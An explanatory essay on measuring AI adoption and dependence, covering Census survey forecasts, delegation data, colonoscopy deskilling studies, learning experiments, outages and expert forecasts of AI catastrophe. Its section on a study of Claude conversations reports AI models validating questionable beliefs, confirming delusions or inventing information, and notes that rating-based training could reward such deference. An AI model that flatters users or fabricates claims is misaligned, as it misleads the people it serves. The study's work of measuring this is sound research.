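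The total can also be accurate when many individual answers are wrong. If five firms in a hundred planned to start using AI but didn't, and five others started without having planned to, the total would be right although ten firms were wrong. The Bureau could check for this, because a business that answers every survey reports again 24 weeks later, near the end of the six months it was asked about. But even accurate six-month expectations are of little use for forecasting AI use in 2030.

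### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

To look further ahead, forecasters often fit a diffusion curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve:

*s*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *s* is the share of firms using AI at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling and *r* sets the speed. The turning point *m* is when the share reaches half the ceiling and growth starts to slow. The equation is easier to use when rearranged:

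ln(*s* / (*K* − *s*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*)

The left-hand side increases by *r* every year, so a forecaster who assumes a ceiling can calculate *r* from two readings and extend the line. The table uses the old question's readings of 3.7% in September 2023 and 10% in September 2025, and extends the line 5.25 years past the second reading, to the end of 2030.

| Step | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
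|---|---|---|
| Left-hand side, September 2023 | ln(3.7/16.3) = −1.48 | ln(3.7/96.3) = −3.26 |
| Left-hand side, September 2025 | ln(10/10) = 0 | ln(10/90) = −2.20 |
| Yearly increase *r* | 0.741 | 0.531 |
| Left-hand side, end of 2030 | 0 + 5.25 × 0.741 = 3.89 | −2.20 + 5.25 × 0.531 = 0.59 |
| Forecast for the end of 2030 | 20/(1 + e^(−3.89)) = 19.6% | 100/(1 + e^(−0.59)) = 64% |

Both curves pass through both readings, but by 2030 adoption has almost stopped in one, while most firms use AI in the other. The higher forecast is also sensitive to the date of the 10% reading. If that reading is dated December 2025 instead, to match a looser description such as "late 2025", the forecasts become 19% and 54%.

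More readings from the same two years would hardly help distinguish the two curves. In September 2024, halfway between the two readings, the first curve gives 6.5% and the second 6.1%. The survey's figure often moves by more than that in two weeks, as it did in early 2026 when it fell from 18.9% to 17.5%. Well before its turning point, every logistic curve looks like exponential growth, which has no ceiling.

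Research on diffusion models reached the same conclusion decades ago. In a 1990 review, *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing*, Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Frank Bass warned that by the time there are enough observations to estimate such a model reliably, it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien found that the estimated final number of adopters is often close to the last number observed. Forecasters who fit these models therefore tend to conclude that a technology has nearly finished spreading, no matter when they make the estimate.

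Commentators made a similar mistake about AI without fitting a curve. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the Census data that the share of Americans employed at firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses. It also cited a survey in which use of generative AI at work dropped from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. But Allen reports that another survey of workers recorded its fastest growth in the quarter ending November 2025. Willison's averages of the Census figures for firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October.

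The rise to 25% doesn't prove that a 20% ceiling was wrong, because that ceiling applied to the old question. The new series doesn't settle the ceiling either. Its values of 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in October 2026 fit both a curve with a 30% ceiling, which puts use at 30% at the end of 2030, and a curve with a 100% ceiling, which puts it at 73%. Use grew faster in the second half of that period than in the first, which is mild evidence against the lower ceiling. But the Bureau replaced its sample in late July 2026, and the new firms may have answered differently.

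Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as which businesses could use AI. In the survey's first months, firms that had no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. If they were right, the ceiling is low, but some may change their minds when their accounting software includes AI. The Metaculus question *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be* lists similar considerations, including that construction, restaurant and hospital jobs can't rely heavily on AI and that building AI into existing software will increase daily use.

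Earlier technologies are a better guide to how fast AI will spread than to how many firms will eventually use it. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, telephones took about six decades to reach 70% of American households, and more recent technologies have generally spread faster. But nearly every household could use a telephone, and nobody knows what share of firms will have a use for AI.

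### Firms, workers and hours

Other surveys give very different figures for the same country and almost the same date. The table shows what each can test.

| Measure | Value | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function (Census Bureau) | 18%, December 2025 | How widely adoption has spread among firms |
| Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI (survey of executives) | 78%, November 2025 | How many workers could have access to AI |
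| Workers using generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41%, November 2025 | Adoption by individuals |
| Workers using it every day (same survey) | 12%, November 2025 | Regular use |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI (same survey) | 5.7%, August 2025 | How much of their work people do with AI |

Allen reports all of these except the last. That one comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey and publish results with the St. Louis Fed. The 5.7% is up from the expert panel's baseline of 4.1%.

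These figures are compatible. Suppose a town has ten firms, one with 91 employees and nine with one each. Only the large firm uses AI, 40 of its staff use it, and each does so for four hours of a 40-hour week. In this town, 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers work for a firm that does, 40% use it themselves, and 4% of working hours involve it. The United States is less extreme, but firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

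Estimates of AI use depend as much on who is sampled as on which unit is counted. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of owners used AI. These owners had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses and are probably more ambitious than most. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but that figure comes from Ramp, whose data cover only its own customers.

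Surveys also disagree about daily use. Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup poll in which 8% of workers used AI daily, four points below the Real-Time Population Survey's November figure. That gap is larger than the second survey's 2.9-point rise over the previous year. Measured growth also depends on the starting month. Mint reports that daily use in the Bick team's survey barely changed, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later, while Allen's figures show 32% growth between November 2024 and November 2025.

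All five measures in the table concern adoption. Work hours are the most useful for a staged forecast, because a worker who tries a chatbot once a week counts as an adopter in the other surveys but hardly raises total hours. However, hours can mislead once people delegate. If an accountant spends ten hours a week preparing reports with a chatbot's help, all ten count as AI use. If she then lets an AI system prepare the reports overnight and spends half an hour a week reading them, her AI hours fall by 95% even though she relies on AI more.

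### Delegation in firms and in conversations with Claude

A longer questionnaire that the Census Bureau added to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026 gives some evidence on delegation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks, meaning that it helped people with work they still did. Since 18% of firms used AI, at most about 6% of all firms (0.34 × 18%) used it to replace tasks or create new ones. Only 2% had reduced employment because of AI. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

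In Goldman Sachs's survey, 18% of the businesses that used AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. These businesses may not all be at an advanced stage of delegation, because one owner might mean that AI sends invoices without review and another that everybody has a chatbot account.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, studies delegation by examining what users do. For its Economic Index, which it launched in February 2025, Claude itself sorts a large sample of conversations into five patterns:

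- Directive: the user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little further discussion.
- Feedback loop: Claude does the task while the user reports back results, such as error messages from a program.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude improve a piece of work together.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to check work the user has done.

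Anthropic counts the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation. Directive conversations come closest to delegation, although a user who hands over a task may still check the result before using it.

The share of directive conversations rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% in August, when automation (49%) slightly exceeded augmentation (47%) for the first time. The shift towards delegation was not steady, however, and in November 2025 automation was down to 45% and augmentation up to 52%. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate far more, with 77% of their use in August 2025 following automation patterns. Because they often build the connection so that a task can run without anyone typing requests, the figure can't be generalized to all companies that use AI.

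The Index covers one company's products, and its users differ from the population. Programmers, for example, account for an unusually large share of conversations. The directive share can therefore change when the mix of users changes, even if each user behaves as before. If 60% of programmers' conversations are directive and 20% of everyone else's are, the overall share is 32% when programmers account for 30% of conversations and 40% when they account for half. A new product feature could have a similar effect, as could a rival that attracts one kind of user.

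A share of conversations also doesn't measure how much work people hand over, because a request to shorten an email counts the same as a request to write a whole program. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a representative survey to measure how American workers use generative AI in their jobs, so its results aren't limited to one company's customers.

The Census Bureau could measure delegation among firms with one more question: "In the last two weeks, did AI make a decision or complete a task that took effect before any employee checked it?" Some managers wouldn't know the answer, and the Bureau would have to keep the wording unchanged for years. But the new question would exclude firms whose staff only ask a chatbot for advice, which the current question counts as AI users.

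## Tests of dependence itself: lost skills, outages and deference to AI

Surveys can count the firms that let AI complete tasks, but a withdrawal test is needed to show whether those firms could manage without it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from studies of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. This evidence is mixed, partly because few studies include all the measurements a withdrawal test needs.

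### Before, with and after

A withdrawal test must measure the same people before they adopt AI, while they use it and after they lose it. Suppose that before adopting AI, accountants find 60% of the errors planted in a set of accounts, and that with AI they find 80%. The table shows three possible results after they lose access.

| Errors found afterwards | What it means |
|---|---|
| 70% | The accountants learned something from using AI |
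| 60% | AI was a useful tool, and they lost no ability |
| 50% | They have lost ability and depend on AI |

In every row, the accountants do worse without AI than they did with it. A researcher who never measured them before they adopted AI would see a drop of 10, 20 or 30 points and could call any of these drops dependence.

Like the hospital audit, this test needs a comparison group. Suppose the accountants drop from 60% to 57%, while colleagues who never used AI improve from 60% to 66% because they have another year's experience. The AI users have lost three percentage points of ability and missed six points of improvement. Only the lost points count as dependence as defined so far, because that definition compares people with their own past. The missed improvement matters most for students and trainees, because they have little skill to lose.

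### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

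Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Once introduced, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

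Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648. Allowing for sampling error, this six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, we would expect the rate with it to be higher than before. Doctors may have become less attentive, with the software making up for only part of this. Or patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate on both kinds of day.

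There is good reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 of the relevant examinations after introducing AI, compared with 795 before. People from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

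The second group included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised its detection rate. But the two centres with the highest rates before AI also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The fall also did not extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six. There was no sign of harm in these numbers, but they are too small to rule it out.

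In an independent commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) concludes that unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain. She adds that it's unclear whether patients in the second period were assigned at random to be examined without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but suggest a milder interpretation. They say doctors may practise spotting growths less because they are focusing more on other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply printed alongside the letter, three of the Polish study's researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

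A comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI that winter would have helped to settle the question.

### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to a complete withdrawal test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is easier to record than adenoma detection because it requires no laboratory analysis. The table compares their results with the Polish ones.

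| Study | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often and two about as often, which is roughly what we would expect if using AI had no lasting effect.

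But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a final rate between about 23% and 31%, and 23% would be a fall of five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. Their final examinations took place an average of 17 months after their first ones, and the extra practice could have hidden a loss caused by AI. The trial had no comparison group for detecting such a loss.

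Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may not conflict. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors become less attentive while they have AI and recover after losing it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this explanation doesn't come from a competing research group. The Norwegian averages cover several months, so they could hide a brief drop in performance at the start. Researchers could check by separately reporting each doctor's first 20 examinations after losing AI.

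A Japanese study counts somewhat against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a single hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies but was not randomised. Ordinary experience gained over the three years could also have offset a loss of skill.

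Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study looked back at only six doctors' records, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

No study has replicated the Polish decline, but none has been precise enough to rule it out. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, which randomly assign each doctor to work first with AI or first without it. Some doctors would then work without AI while others used it, so a change in the patients would affect both groups.

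### Experiments on practice and learning

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, which removes most of the doubt about who used it and why, but they are usually short.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. About half could consult a chatbot that already had the solutions. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The AI group got 57% of these right and skipped 20%, while the control group got 74% right and skipped 11%.

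Part of this gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions than the remaining AI users. To fix this, the researchers ran a second, larger experiment that selected people by a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, with 71% right in the AI group and 77% in the control group. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

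The second experiment began with a test, so it also provides a measurement from before AI use. The table shows how results changed for people who used the chatbot in different ways.

| Use of the chatbot, as reported by participants | Share of the AI group | Solved alone at the end | Change since the initial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
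| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | +1 point |

On average, the AI group scored about four points lower on the final test than on the initial one. This drop could have causes other than lost ability. The initial problems were easy, and if the final ones were harder, the control group may have kept its score up only because it had practised. The AI group would then have missed some practice without losing any skill. People also seem unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. They may have been annoyed at losing the chatbot, or unwilling to make an effort when their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

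The comparison between kinds of users is even weaker, because participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start, even though their initial scores were similar. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

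Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students allowed to use AI while studying did better on later tests without it, the opposite of what one would expect from the fraction experiments. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 3.9 points higher on the second.

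The way the students used AI probably explains much of the difference from the fraction experiments. Most of them used it to explain concepts, and only 9% of users relied on it mainly to do the work for them. Those 9% submitted better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without AI. The pattern is only suggestive because the students again chose how to use AI, but it fits the results for people who asked the fraction chatbot for hints.

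Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, but AI often lets people finish sooner. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, those without AI spent an average of 11.4 minutes on one task, and those with AI spent 5.9. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with AI. The students with AI may have remembered less because AI did the thinking, or just because they spent about half as long looking at the code. The reason hardly matters for a withdrawal test, but it does for preventing the loss. If time is the cause, students could spend the minutes they save on further practice.

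Results for working adults are equally mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who learned with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and they had not finished significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes cite several studies with better news:

- Customer-support agents showed signs of having learned from an AI assistant.
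- Adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI.
- Senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting tool, but junior ones did not.

Other experiments found no lasting effect. In one by Fan and colleagues, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, ChatGPT improved users' essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and no worse after losing it. The same paper warns that experiments such as those on fractions and the programming library do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill.

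The prediction that AI will make people less able is therefore too broad. The evidence better supports predicting that people who have AI produce the answer will learn less than people who work it out themselves. Most of these experiments studied people who were acquiring a skill, so they provide little evidence about how quickly experts lose one. The colonoscopy studies remain more relevant to that question, despite their faults.

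### Outages, bans and refusals

A technical failure, a court order or a dispute with a supplier sometimes cuts off a whole organisation or country from AI. Such an event can test dependence on a larger scale than any experiment could. It also affects things that a test of individual skill would miss, such as deadlines and staffing levels set on the assumption that AI is available.

Suppose a government blocks a chatbot, and programmers in that country go from completing 50 tasks a week to 40. In a neighbouring country that still has the chatbot, programmers go from 50 to 47 because of a public holiday. The block then accounts for about seven of the ten tasks lost each week. That is how much the chatbot was helping them, but researchers can't tell whether they had come to depend on it without knowing how many tasks they completed before they adopted it.

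Short outages can make dependence look worse than it is. A customer-service office might answer 200 emails a day before it has AI and 300 with it. During a one-day outage it might answer only 150, because staff put the difficult emails aside until the software returns, and then 400 the next day. That averages 275 a day, well above its old level. A month-long outage would be a much better test, since staff could not keep postponing the work.

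Long interruptions have a different problem, because organisations use the time to find a replacement. A government department that loses one company's AI model and switches to a competitor's has shown that it did not depend on the first supplier, but it may still be unable to work without any AI. Notice also matters. A department that can replace a model within six months but not within a day is vulnerable to a sudden outage, but it can still leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes. A report on such a case should therefore state how much notice the department had, what it used instead, and which tasks it stopped doing.

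Refusal to work without AI is harder to interpret, because people may be unwilling rather than unable. Butler confused the two in his test of servitude. Researchers who want to study programmers without AI need volunteers who will give it up, and many may decline. Those who decline may still be able to work without it, but find the work tedious or fear falling behind their colleagues.

Refusals can still distort the result. Suppose 40 of 100 programmers refuse to take part, and these 40 would perform 30% worse without AI than they did before they had it, while the other 60 have lost nothing. The true average loss is 12%, but a study of the volunteers would find none. If people refuse only out of impatience, the volunteers' result is about right. Researchers could learn something about why people refuse by offering more money. A programmer who accepts for an extra $50 an hour was evidently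 able to do the work but didn't want to do it for the original pay.

Employers can avoid the problem by deciding for everyone when AI is available, as the Polish centres did when the software switched off automatically on certain dates. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals routinely schedule periods of work or simulation without AI, and track performance with and without it as separate indicators. They intend this to preserve skills, but the records would also serve as a regular withdrawal test if the hospital began keeping them before it bought the software.

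### Deference in conversations with Claude

People can also depend on AI for judgement, as when they ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner and follow its advice without reflection. A test of skill would not detect this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The first two authors were at Anthropic, and two others had helped write the gradual disempowerment thesis.

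The study uses "disempowerment" in a narrower sense than that thesis does. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically her own, or acts against her values. The definition concerns one person in one situation, not whether citizens can steer their institutions. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

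Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values. An AI model rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, and the researchers did not read the conversations. The table gives examples from the scales for the three main types.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
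|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

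Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer but occurred in more than one in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any type depended heavily on the subject. It was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% in those on software development.

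The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

The potential rates could be wrong in either direction. The AI model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that measure would count a "moderate" rating and a "severe" rating of the same conversation as agreement. Small errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly labelled one in 3,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of those would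 be mistakes.

One of the study's other scales, for reliance and dependency, is closer to a withdrawal test. At the moderate level, users have difficulty functioning without AI and are distressed when they can't use it. At the severe level, they say things like "I can't get through my day without you". Severe cases again occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. But whether someone writes this may not show how well they would cope during an outage.

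Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new versions of Claude around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have begun to submit ratings.

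The share could rise just because different people submit ratings, as the directive share in Anthropic's Economic Index could rise because the mix of users changes. Repeating the December analysis on a random sample every few months would avoid the bias from voluntary ratings, and reporting each subject separately would show whether the mix of subjects had changed. Only Anthropic could do this, because it holds the conversations.

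Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of deference, and a company that trains its models to earn good ratings could encourage it without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues also consider the less troubling explanation that some people simply want to defer.

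## Linking early signs to claims about the distant future

Withdrawal tests and records of conversations show how much people rely on AI today. The most serious claims concern the end of the century, and nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in 2030. But a forecaster can say now which events by 2030 would make her more or less confident in such a claim, and by how much. Anyone can check whether those events happen and whether she changes her confidence as she said she would.

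### How far a sign should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the claim that by 2100 people will have lost the ability to steer their institutions. As an early sign, she chooses the test in which auditors slip wrong decisions into the files that officials approve. The sign appears if officials in most countries that run the test catch fewer than half of the errors in 2030. She gives this a 60% chance if her claim about 2100 is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Out of 100 possible futures, she therefore expects:

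| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Claim false | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

If the sign appears, the claim is true in 12 of the 28 remaining futures, so she should raise her probability to 43%. If it doesn't, the claim is true in 8 of 72, and she should go down to 11%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(claim, given sign) = P(claim) × P(sign, given claim) / P(sign) = 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.28 = 43%

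If a sign is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, seeing it gives a forecaster no reason to change her estimate. Suppose she thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and the sign has a 60% chance of appearing either way. Out of 100 possible futures, the sign would appear in 12 of the 20 where the claim is true and 48 of the 80 where it is false. The claim would be true in 12 of those 60 futures, which is still 20%. Rising use of AI is close to being such a sign, because people who fear gradual disempowerment and people who consider AI a normal technology both expect it.

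If she would raise her estimate on seeing the sign, she must lower it on not seeing it, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 20% (0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%).

The weak point is that the 60% and the 20% are themselves judgements. If officials would also miss most of the errors in half of the futures where the claim is false, seeing the sign should raise her estimate only to 23%.

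### Conditional trees

Good early signs are hard to think of, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has tested a way of finding them. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them on AI risk, and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how much each would change the probability of a final outcome. In this study, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

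Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for the final outcome, then proposed events by about 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee chose the best event, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and then did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and the researchers used these ratings, among others, to choose questions for a longer survey of the superforecasters and 11 experts.

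To compare the questions, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome each answer should remove. Uncertainty, or entropy, is highest when a probability *p* is 50% and zero when it is 0 or 100%:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Informativeness = 1 − (expected uncertainty after the answer / uncertainty now)

The forecaster with the planted errors currently forecasts 20%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.722. There is a 28% chance that her early sign will move her forecast to 43%, where her uncertainty would be 0.985, and a 72% chance that it will move it to 11%, where her uncertainty would be 0.503. Her expected uncertainty is then 0.28 × 0.985 + 0.72 × 0.503 = 0.638, so the sign removes about 12% of her original uncertainty (1 − 0.638/0.722). On this measure, a question that settled the matter would score 100%. An event that would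 completely change her mind scores low if she thinks it will almost certainly not happen.

The table shows average answers to five of the questions.

| Event | Chance, superforecasters | Informativeness | Chance, experts | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year autonomously | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |
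| By 2030, AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |
| By 2050, AI does executives' whole jobs at top companies, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level | 21% | 0.26% | 46% | 1.12% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned (acting as people intend) | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |

Both groups ranked the first event highest among the questions for 2030. It is also the closest to disempowerment as defined here. The event would occur if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

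The superforecasters' high average comes mostly from one person, who gave this event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That scenario accounted for half of this person's estimated extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), so the question scored 25% on their forecast. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%.

Autonomous purchases are a sign of delegation, and the superforecasters thought they provided almost no evidence about extinction. Such purchases might still provide a good deal of evidence about whether companies could manage without AI, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

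The last row shows that people can read the same event in opposite ways. If no aligned, highly capable AI existed by 2070, the experts would become more worried, but the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would conclude that nobody had built highly capable AI. Forecasters who want to use such a sign to settle an argument therefore have to write down in advance whether it should raise or lower concern.

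McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For the superforecasters, the interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. If the two kinds were equally informative, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. But most of the interview questions had passed a filter that favoured informative ones, while the platform questions were chosen only for popularity. Without the single 25% score, the ratio would be about six.

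A sign's informativeness depends on how much forecasters expect to learn from it, and they could be wrong. Between July 2023 and the following spring, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, years before any of the questions were due to resolve. The researchers suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted. Anyone can take part through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the question about 2100 with four of the most informative signs.

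### Two groups who tried to settle their disagreement

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk from AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had a financial incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

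Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for worrying about AI. The institute therefore brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in spring 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Participants debated online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The question was now whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

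| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
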